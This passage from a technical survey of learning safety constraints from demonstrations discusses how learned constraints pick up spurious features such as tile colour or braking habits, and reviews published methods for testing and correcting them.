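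| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 113 m |

A learner that watches the car with weak brakes will forbid driving at 20 m/s within 50 m of the wall. This constraint is correct for that car, whose driver had to avoid those states, but half of the forbidden stretch is safe for the car with strong brakes. Although the brakes influenced what the driver avoided, the learned constraint includes only speed and distance, so nothing in it shows that it is specific to one car.

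The constraint can be dangerous in the other direction, when it is learned from a car with strong brakes and applied to one with weak brakes. The learner infers that 20 m/s is acceptable 30 m from the wall, but at that speed and distance the car with weak brakes will hit the wall at 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) even if it brakes fully. An emergency system that intervenes only when the car enters a forbidden state would therefore act too late.

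A planner that looks ahead would avoid this crash if it had an accurate model of the weak brakes. From 30 m away, the car cannot stop without entering the states that the strong-braked car's constraint forbids, so the planner would start braking at 50 m, just as it would if it were given only the wall's position. The paper agrees that constraints from a perfectly agile vehicle transfer well in this sense. The braking example contradicts its claim that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle would make a less agile one too cautious, because any route on which the weak-braked car can still stop also keeps it out of the strong-braked car's smaller tube.

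The paper argues for its conclusions about transfer but does not test them experimentally. Its experiments test only whether learners recover tubes at all. Two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, had to avoid a circular obstacle in about 200 tasks. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the computed tube, and both the constraint and the tube were larger for the less agile car. The paper attributes the remaining errors to limited coverage.

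Some constraints do transfer between very different bodies. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to a simple point-like robot and to the original robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. With constraints from the two comparison methods, they earned less reward than an agent trained without regard to constraints. Robots with different joints share few state variables, so the constraint presumably concerned something like position. Transfer is also less likely to go wrong if a robot can stop or turn almost at once, because the tube is then hardly larger than the failure set.

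The paper on tubes considers one remedy, learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the learner received the distance to the wall but not the speed, a driver who crept up to the wall would show that every distance is permitted. The learner would then forbid only the wall, but it could no longer represent a real speed limit.

The paper also proposes collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, the combined constraint forbids only the shorter distances learned from the car with strong brakes, and adding a third car with even better brakes would shorten them further. However, the combined constraint would omit a real hazard if even one of the learned constraints had missed it, and it would still forbid a colour that every driver happened to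 avoid.

### Limits of the controls

A robot can be capable of more than the demonstrator's controls allow. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrations given with a joystick that controls only some of a robot arm's axes at a time. These demonstrations are slow and broken into segments. On a real arm, a cloned policy took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. A policy trained on a learned reward for progress towards the goal, regardless of the expert's actions, took 12 seconds. This evidence concerns cloned policies and learned rewards rather than inferred constraints.

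A constraint learner could infer a prohibition from the same limitation. Suppose the arm has to move 30 cm to the right and 40 cm forward, at up to 10 cm/s along each axis. Moving one axis at a time takes 7 seconds, and moving both together takes 4. The demonstrator never moves both together, although doing so would save time, so the inference rule implies that diagonal movement is forbidden.

The 2018 algorithm of Chou and colleagues can avoid this mistake because its known constraints include the demonstrator's control limits. It therefore never treats a diagonal movement that the joystick cannot produce as a rejected option. The engineer has to supply the limits of the joystick, not those of the arm. But Li and colleagues point out that the limits may be unknown and that some exist to protect the hardware. A learner that ignored every limit as a side effect of the controls could discard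 a real constraint.

### Rejected trajectories as evidence

When the assumed reward is correct, higher-reward trajectories that the demonstrator could have taken are valuable evidence of constraints. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid containing a U-shaped forbidden region. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 possible sets of forbidden cells, but taking the higher-reward trajectories into account reduces these to three. Further tasks can't distinguish between the three, because no task has a higher-reward trajectory that passes through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

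They also prove that a learner can be certain a state is forbidden only if the state lies within the distance the system can travel in one time step from the edge of the forbidden region. For a car at 30 m/s with a time step of 0.1 seconds, that distance is 3 m. A shortcut through the middle of the region also crosses its edge, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator rejected the shortcut.

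CF-KKT (Zhang et al., 2026), described earlier, combines synthetic rejected trajectories with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. It uses a learned dynamics model to try 64 random variations of each 24-step piece of a demonstration, and keeps those that earn more reward than the expert's actions. The comparison includes an estimate of future reward, so that a variation doesn't count as better merely because it gains early and ends in a bad position. Zhang and colleagues prove that a variation that passes this test must violate the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the reward, the model and the estimate of future reward are exact.

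CF-KKT broke the true constraint less often than a method that also trains on recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, the share of time steps with a violation was 4–9% for CF-KKT and 14–21% for the other method. In five tasks with simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35–97%.

CF-KKT's maps of the mazes were also more accurate, with an average score of 0.71 against 0.43 for the comparison method. The score was the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, divided by the total area they covered together. For this score, Zhang and colleagues adjusted every map to mark the 15% of positions with the highest costs as forbidden. The score therefore measures whether a method finds the right places, but not whether it forbids too much.

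Another of their tests can. They measured how many steps each learned constraint would allow in recordings of imperfect behaviour from the five robot tasks.

| Robot and constraint | Allowed by the true constraint | KKT conditions only | Rejected trajectories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint movement | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
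| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

A learner trained only on rejected trajectories forbade everything. Also checking the KKT conditions on the expert's behaviour corrected most of this, but the full method still allowed less than the true constraint in all five tasks. In Hopper, it wrongly rejected at least 21% of all steps, or nearly half of the permitted ones.

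Part of the excess may arise because CF-KKT raises the average cost over a whole trajectory, including harmless steps. Between 92% and 100% of the variations it selected broke the true constraint at some point, so the method usually identifies forbidden trajectories correctly. But in the Hopper task, a quarter of the states in the selected variations were permitted. In the HalfCheetah task, none of the selected variations broke the constraint at the first step, while 83% were in violation at the last. Some of those early states may belong to the backward reachable tube, but others were probably penalized only because they preceded a violation.

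### A reason missing from the reward

These tests used simulated experts with no motives beyond the task and the constraint. A human expert may reject a faster trajectory for a reason missing from the reward, such as the rough surface on the earlier board.

Suppose a bus driver brakes gently because passengers are standing, but the nominal reward counts only time. From 15 m/s, he slows at 1.5 m/s² and stops after 75 m and 10 seconds. He could have held his speed for 2.5 seconds and then braked at 3 m/s², stopping in the same place after a total of 7.5 seconds. CF-KKT would treat this faster stop as forbidden. The KKT conditions would not correct the error, because they use the same reward, and gentle braking is optimal under that reward only if a constraint prohibits harder braking.

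The learner might therefore mistake a preference for comfort for a hard limit of 1.5 m/s² on braking. If a child then ran into the road 30 m ahead, the bus would need to brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop in time. Under the learned constraint, it would reach the child at 11.6 m/s.

Zhang and colleagues tested imperfect rewards by replacing the exact reward with a neural network's approximation. In the Ant task with limits on joint movement, violations rose from 15 to 89 steps in 1,000. They fell only to 67 when the network was also trained to match how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. But the networks learned from the complete reward, so the test shows the effect of an inaccurate reward rather than one that omits a motive.

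A graded rule can reduce the error. In an experiment with human steering in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. Above that threshold, the probability fell steadily, reaching zero when the costs were equal. Applied to a ten-minute bus trip, with time as the cost, this rule would give a trip with one faster stop a 4% probability of being unsafe. Twenty faster stops would save 50 seconds and raise the probability to 83%, so the rule can still mistake a driver's consistent habit for a constraint.

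Recordings of other routes would not help either, because those buses also carry passengers. The same drivers would probably brake harder when returning to the depot with empty buses, and recordings of those trips would be evidence against the false limit.

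## How to test and correct a learned constraint

Recordings of empty buses would help only someone who already suspected the braking limit. An engineer with a newly trained constraint network first has to find out which features its costs depend on, and then whether they are the right ones. We know that heat is the right feature on the board with red and hot tiles, so we can use that board to see what each test can reveal and what it misses.

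### Plotting the cost against one feature

A partial dependence plot shows how a network's average output changes with one input feature. The researcher sets that feature to the same value in every recorded state, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the network's outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve.

Suppose the training boards had 100 tiles, of which 20 were red and hot and 80 were blue and cool. Four quite different networks could give the red, hot tiles a cost of 1 and the blue, cool tiles a cost of 0.

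| What the network forbids | Average cost, all tiles set to blue → red | Average cost, all tiles set to cool → hot | Cool tile recoloured blue → red | Hot tile recoloured red → blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tiles | 0 → 1 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Hot tiles | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Tiles that are red or hot | 0.2 → 1 | 0.2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Only tiles that are both | 0 → 0.2 | 0 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

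A researcher who only compared recorded red tiles with recorded blue ones would see the cost rise from 0 to 1 for all four networks, and would see the same rise between recorded cool and hot tiles. Partial dependence plots distinguish the four networks, but they are unreliable because colour and heat are correlated. The "all red" average covers 100 states, and 80 of them are cool red tiles, which never occurred in training. The network extrapolates for those tiles, so its output could differ between training runs. Averaging can also hide a dangerous error. The last network gives every recorded hot tile a cost of 1, but its curve for heat rises only to 0.2, which a researcher could mistake for a minor effect.

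Liu and colleagues drew such plots for learned constraints on five simulated robots, each with a limit on its position along one axis. They paired each curve with a histogram of how often the test runs reached each position, which helps identify positions with little data. On the tile board, though, separate histograms of color and temperature would show 20 red tiles and 20 hot ones, but not that cool red tiles were missing.

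The plots showed only position, the feature in the true constraint. One of the robots, HalfCheetah, runs backwards more easily than forwards and is not allowed to go further back than −3. An agent that ignores the limit will mostly run backwards, so a network could learn to penalise backward movement as well as position. A curve that rises at −3 would show that the network uses position, but would not rule out a penalty on running backwards.

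### Changing only the colour

The last two columns of the table come from a more direct test. The researcher changes only the colour of one state and compares the costs before and after. This needs no expert and doesn't expose a robot to heat. The greedy learner returned "red" on the original board, so its cost for the tile on route B would drop from 1 to 0 if the tile turned blue.

The researcher has to recolour both a cool, safe tile and a hot, dangerous one. The network that forbids only hot red tiles allows a cool tile whatever its colour, so testing only a cool tile would make the network seem to ignore colour. Recolouring a hot red tile blue shows that the network would let an agent walk onto it.

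Changing one property of a camera image is harder than changing one number in a list. It usually requires a simulator or careful editing, and the network may respond to traces of the edit. The modified state is also unfamiliar to the network, as in the partial dependence plot, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several networks trained on the same recordings. Even a real change in cost may be correct. For example, a driving constraint may rightly become stricter in the dark on an unlit road, so someone still has to know whether the feature is a hazard.

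### Running the constraint where colour and heat are separate

We can test the agent's behaviour on the second board from earlier, which has a cool red tile on one direct path and a hot blue tile on the other. A detour around the cool tile counts as a needless refusal, and a step onto the hot tile counts as a missed hazard.

| What the network forbids | Needless refusals | Missed hazards | Total reward |
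|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tiles | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Red tiles | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Tiles that are red or hot | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Only tiles that are both | 0 | 1 | −6 |

Reward alone could mislead, because a network that sends the agent across a hot tile earns the highest reward. A single accuracy figure could mislead too. If a test board had 95 cool red tiles and 5 hot blue ones, a network that forbade nothing would be right about 95% of the tiles but miss every hot one.

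Violation rate and reward, the two standard measures for learned constraints, don't replace these counts. On Liu and colleagues' simulated walking robot, the adversarial method had no violations and a reward of 28, while the maximum-entropy method had violations in 19% of runs and a reward of 127. The adversarial method may have learned an overly restrictive constraint. Or its policy may have been bad at walking, since a run also ends when the robot falls, and a robot that falls early breaks no constraint. Checking the learned cost at each state the policy avoided or entered would separate the two explanations.

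Each test tile should lie on a path that the agent would otherwise prefer, since the researcher learns nothing when an agent avoids a tile it had no reason to cross. If an agent avoids all 29 hot blue tiles in independent layouts, its rate of missed hazards is below 10% with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 tiles. The researcher can inspect each planned path before the robot moves, so the robot need not touch any of the tiles.

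A constraint learned for a vehicle may be right to forbid states near a hazard. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* implies that a correct learner will forbid states from which a crash is unavoidable, as well as the crash itself. The test should therefore use the demonstrator's vehicle and count a state as needlessly forbidden only if that vehicle could still have avoided a crash from there.

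### Recording more demonstrations

If these tests show that a network penalises colour, the easiest correction is often to record more demonstrations of the same kind. A demonstrator who takes route B walks over a cool red tile, which rules out red as the constraint. If each independent demonstration takes B with probability p, the chance that none of N demonstrations takes it is (1 − p)ᴺ. For this to fall below 5%, N must exceed ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

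| Route B | Probability of taking B | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward −5, as the learner assumes | 0.731 | 3 |
| True reward −8 because of a rough surface | 0.119 | 24 |
| True reward −12 because of a worse surface | 0.0025 | 1,211 |
| Contains a hot tile | 0 | No number is enough |

The engineer doesn't know which row applies. A learner with no measure of roughness will compute the first row and report that three demonstrations are enough. After 24 trips along C, its data would look the same whether B was unpleasant, hot or forbidden for being red.

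### Placing a demonstration

Closing route C and asking for one more demonstration is far more efficient. Only A and B then remain, and a demonstrator who has to avoid heat will take B, however rough it is. If constraints are hard, that single walk over the cool red tile rules out "no red tiles" as a constraint. The demonstrator must be free to refuse, because someone who was obeying "no red tiles" would have no permitted route and might otherwise cross a red tile to finish the task.

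If the constraint is only a penalty, the walk is still evidence, though weaker. A person who disliked all red tiles equally would have no reason to prefer B to the shorter route A, and would take B with probability 0.269. Someone who had to avoid heat would take B every time. One walk along B therefore favours "hot" by 3.7 to 1, and three independent walks along B favour it by 51 to 1.

Closing C doesn't distinguish the two rules if the tile on B is hot too, because the demonstrator would refuse B under either one. The researcher would first have to paint a cool tile red, and to think of doing that, they would have to suspect that colour is the problem.

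The nearest published method seems to be GP-ACL, from *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025). It learns constraints with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and repeatedly chooses start and goal states for demonstrations that should reduce this uncertainty. On the tile board, it could choose a start and goal on opposite sides of the cool red tile. If crossing takes 2 steps and going around takes 10, a demonstrator who cares only about heat will cross with 99.97% probability. But the method would choose these points only if its model treated colour and heat as separate inputs and was uncertain about their combination.

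*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) presents a way to choose where the learner explores and proves limits on how many samples it needs. An agent that explores a cool red tile learns what happens there, but it can tell whether the constraint forbids red tiles or hot ones only if it also learns what the expert would do.

A neural learner may need many placed walks. Suppose its first policy crosses cool red tiles in 25 of 100 runs, and the cost is again one minus the demonstrators' share of the crossings. One placed walk lowers the cost only to 0.96, and 25 walks lower it to 0.5. An engineer could give the placed walk extra weight in training, but that would also give extra weight to any mistake in it.

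Liu and colleagues tested faulty demonstrations by adding random actions to the expert's behaviour until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the true constraint. The learned policies broke the constraint more often and their rewards fell, especially with the adversarial and classifier methods. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although it too got much worse at 80%. A learner that can ignore an occasional bad walk is useful because human demonstrators make mistakes, but it may also ignore the one walk that refutes the "red" constraint.

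### Asking the expert

A question such as "May the robot cross a cool red tile?" can replace the walk. De Haan and colleagues use expert queries in a similar way for cloned policies.

A few questions to an expert can separate many candidates. Suppose 1,000 features always occur together in the recordings and exactly one is the hazard. The researcher describes a state with half of the remaining candidates and asks the expert whether it is hazardous. Each answer eliminates about half of them, so ten questions are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This assumes that the expert can judge odd combinations that may never occur in practice, and that no hazard depends on two features at once.

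Experts can also answer wrongly. If an expert errs one time in ten, each answer favors the right feature by only 9 to 1. Experts may also find it hard to state a rule they follow by habit, and a demonstration in a chosen situation would then be more reliable. Researchers can use neither method with drivers filmed from a drone, because they can't question the drivers or choose the situations they face.

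### Choosing where the expert starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to correct cloned policies without querying the expert or knowing the reward. The researcher randomizes the starting state of each demonstration, and an algorithm then decides which inputs to hide from the policy.

For each input, the algorithm looks for a variable in the starting state that is statistically related to both that input and one of the expert's next few actions. If it finds none, it masks the input. It measures these relations with Hoeffding's D, a statistic between −0.5 and 1 that is positive when two quantities depend on each other, using one pair of values from each demonstration. Since real measurements are imperfect, the algorithm ignores values of D below a small threshold (0.001 in one of the two experiments).

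That experiment used CartPole, in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. Pfrommer and colleagues added a square to the corner of the image that turned green or red depending on the expert's previous action, much like the brake light. During a run, past actions affect both the square and the cart, so the two are related. Random placement at the start of a run breaks this link. A network had compressed each image into three numbers, and the algorithm masked the one that represented the square.

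The other experiment used Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. The position of a red dot in the corner showed the two previous motor commands. Averaged over five runs, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning in both tasks and came close to a policy trained with the corner covered by hand, although a gap remained in Reacher. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to the image compression, which didn't fully separate the dot from the rest of the scene.

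With unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm provably won't mask an input that influences the expert. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert's policy doesn't change over time and that the expert reacts within a fixed number of steps. There is no guarantee that the algorithm will mask every misleading input.

On the tile board, starting the demonstrator on random tiles would not help if every red tile were hot. Heat would be related to both redness and the demonstrator's next move, so the algorithm would keep colour as an input. The researcher would have to randomise the tiles' colour and temperature separately. Colour would then be unrelated to the demonstrator's moves, so the algorithm would mask it. A constraint learner that received only the remaining inputs could no longer choose "red". The proof requires that every state have some chance of being the starting state, which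 is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous on a real road, where one such state is a car travelling at 30 m/s just in front of a wall.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes de Haan and colleagues' interventions and related remedies as heuristic or environment-specific. Some later work on cloned policies avoids interventions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses a fixed set of demonstrations, with earlier parts of each trajectory serving as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects an input but is unrelated to the hidden confounder, so it can be used to estimate how the expert responds to the input alone. An instrument for colour would have to change a tile's colour without changing its heat, and recordings in which red and hot always coincide contain no such variable.

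### Comparing groups of demonstrators

When nobody can intervene, differences between demonstrators may partly substitute for an intervention. Suppose one group walked on boards where every red tile was hot, and avoided all 950 red tiles on its direct paths. A second group met 50 red tiles, half of them cool, and avoided only the 25 hot ones. In the pooled data, people avoided 97.5% of red tiles, so a network might well penalise red. But the first group avoided 100% of red tiles and the second only 50%, while both avoided every hot tile. An invariance method selects heat because heat predicts behaviour equally well in both groups.

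*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* applies this principle to learned rewards. For each group of experts, its training objective includes a penalty that grows when rescaling the reward would improve its fit to that group. In small gridworlds, the penalty equals the squared difference between the average features of the group's trajectories and the average features predicted from the learned reward. A reward that fits the largest group well and the others badly therefore receives a high penalty.

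In one gridworld, three groups of trajectories connected the same two corners by different paths. The groups were very unequal in size (40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the paper's text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to a caption). Standard methods overfitted to the recorded paths, while the invariance penalty produced a reward that took all three groups into account. In a second gridworld, five groups of 50 trajectories crossed the grid, and only the invariant reward increased steadily towards the goal.

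The paper also reports tests on simulated robots. For each robot, a reward was learned from ten demonstrations, the masses of the robot's body parts were changed, and a new policy was trained on the learned reward. The table shows the true reward earned with one of three base algorithms. The smoothness penalty is a general precaution against overfitting and does not use differences between experts.

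| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty works better than no penalty on every robot, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah the smoothness penalty does about as well. Much of the improvement on those two may therefore have nothing to do with spurious correlations. The strength of the invariance penalty was also chosen separately for each robot, and the paper names this dependence as its main limitation. The experts differed only by random noise in their actions, so the robot experiments don't test the case where only some experts share a misleading feature.

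Testing for invariance across groups can't expose a spurious constraint if every group shares the correlation. If the same tiles are red and hot on every board, "red" predicts behaviour as well as "hot" does in each group. The test can also remove a real constraint that applies to only some demonstrators, such as a speed limit for trucks, and the learner would then miss a hazard.

More recent work applies the same idea to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward learned from people's judgements. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine a response's quality from those that don't, such as its length, and tries to make the learned reward insensitive to the factors that don't.

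### Estimating uncertainty

An engineer can use uncertainty estimates to decide when to add a demonstration or ask a question. For example, if "red" and "hot" explain the existing demonstrations equally well, a cool red tile is the obvious one to ask about. The estimate can show that both explanations fit, but the engineer needs new information to decide between them.

Neural methods may not expose uncertainty about which feature explains a constraint. Liu and colleagues' variational method gives each state-action pair a probability distribution over how far to allow it, and requires the agent to satisfy every constraint sampled from these distributions. This makes the agent cautious. On HalfCheetah it never broke the limit, compared with violation rates of 40% and 47% for the maximum-entropy and classifier methods. But the distributions describe individual state-action pairs, not rival explanations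 such as "red" and "hot". A network that has learned to rely on colour could make confident but wrong predictions for both the cool red tile and the hot blue one.

The confidence-aware method of Subramanian and colleagues compares each new trajectory with every demonstration. A network turns these comparisons into counts for and against the trajectory being permitted, and the counts define a distribution over the probability that it is permitted. The method takes a cautious value from the lower end of this distribution as the trajectory's score. At 90% confidence, a trajectory with two demonstrations fully in its favour and none against scores 0.46, and one with ten scores 0.81, so more demonstrations loosen the constraint.

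Users can also set a target reward and keep adding demonstrations until the learned policy reaches it. For a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, raising the target from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed. On the tile board, an agent that avoids red earns −6. A user who set a target of −5 would know that something was wrong, but a user satisfied with −6 would stop after the first demonstration.

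The score depends on how the network measures similarity. If it compares trajectories mainly by colour, a path over a hot blue tile will resemble demonstrations over cool blue tiles, and ten such demonstrations could give that path the same score of 0.81. Subramanian and colleagues checked their probabilities on 250 permitted and 250 forbidden trajectories, and found them more accurate than the variational method's in four of five robot tasks. Those trajectories came from the tasks used in training, so the check would not reveal an error that appears only when two features that occurred together in training no longer do.

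Subramanian and colleagues also assume that the nominal reward is known, and list this as a limitation. A learner with the wrong reward can infer "red" with near-certain confidence, as with the rough surface on route B. An engineer who asks for more evidence only when confidence is low would then never close route C.
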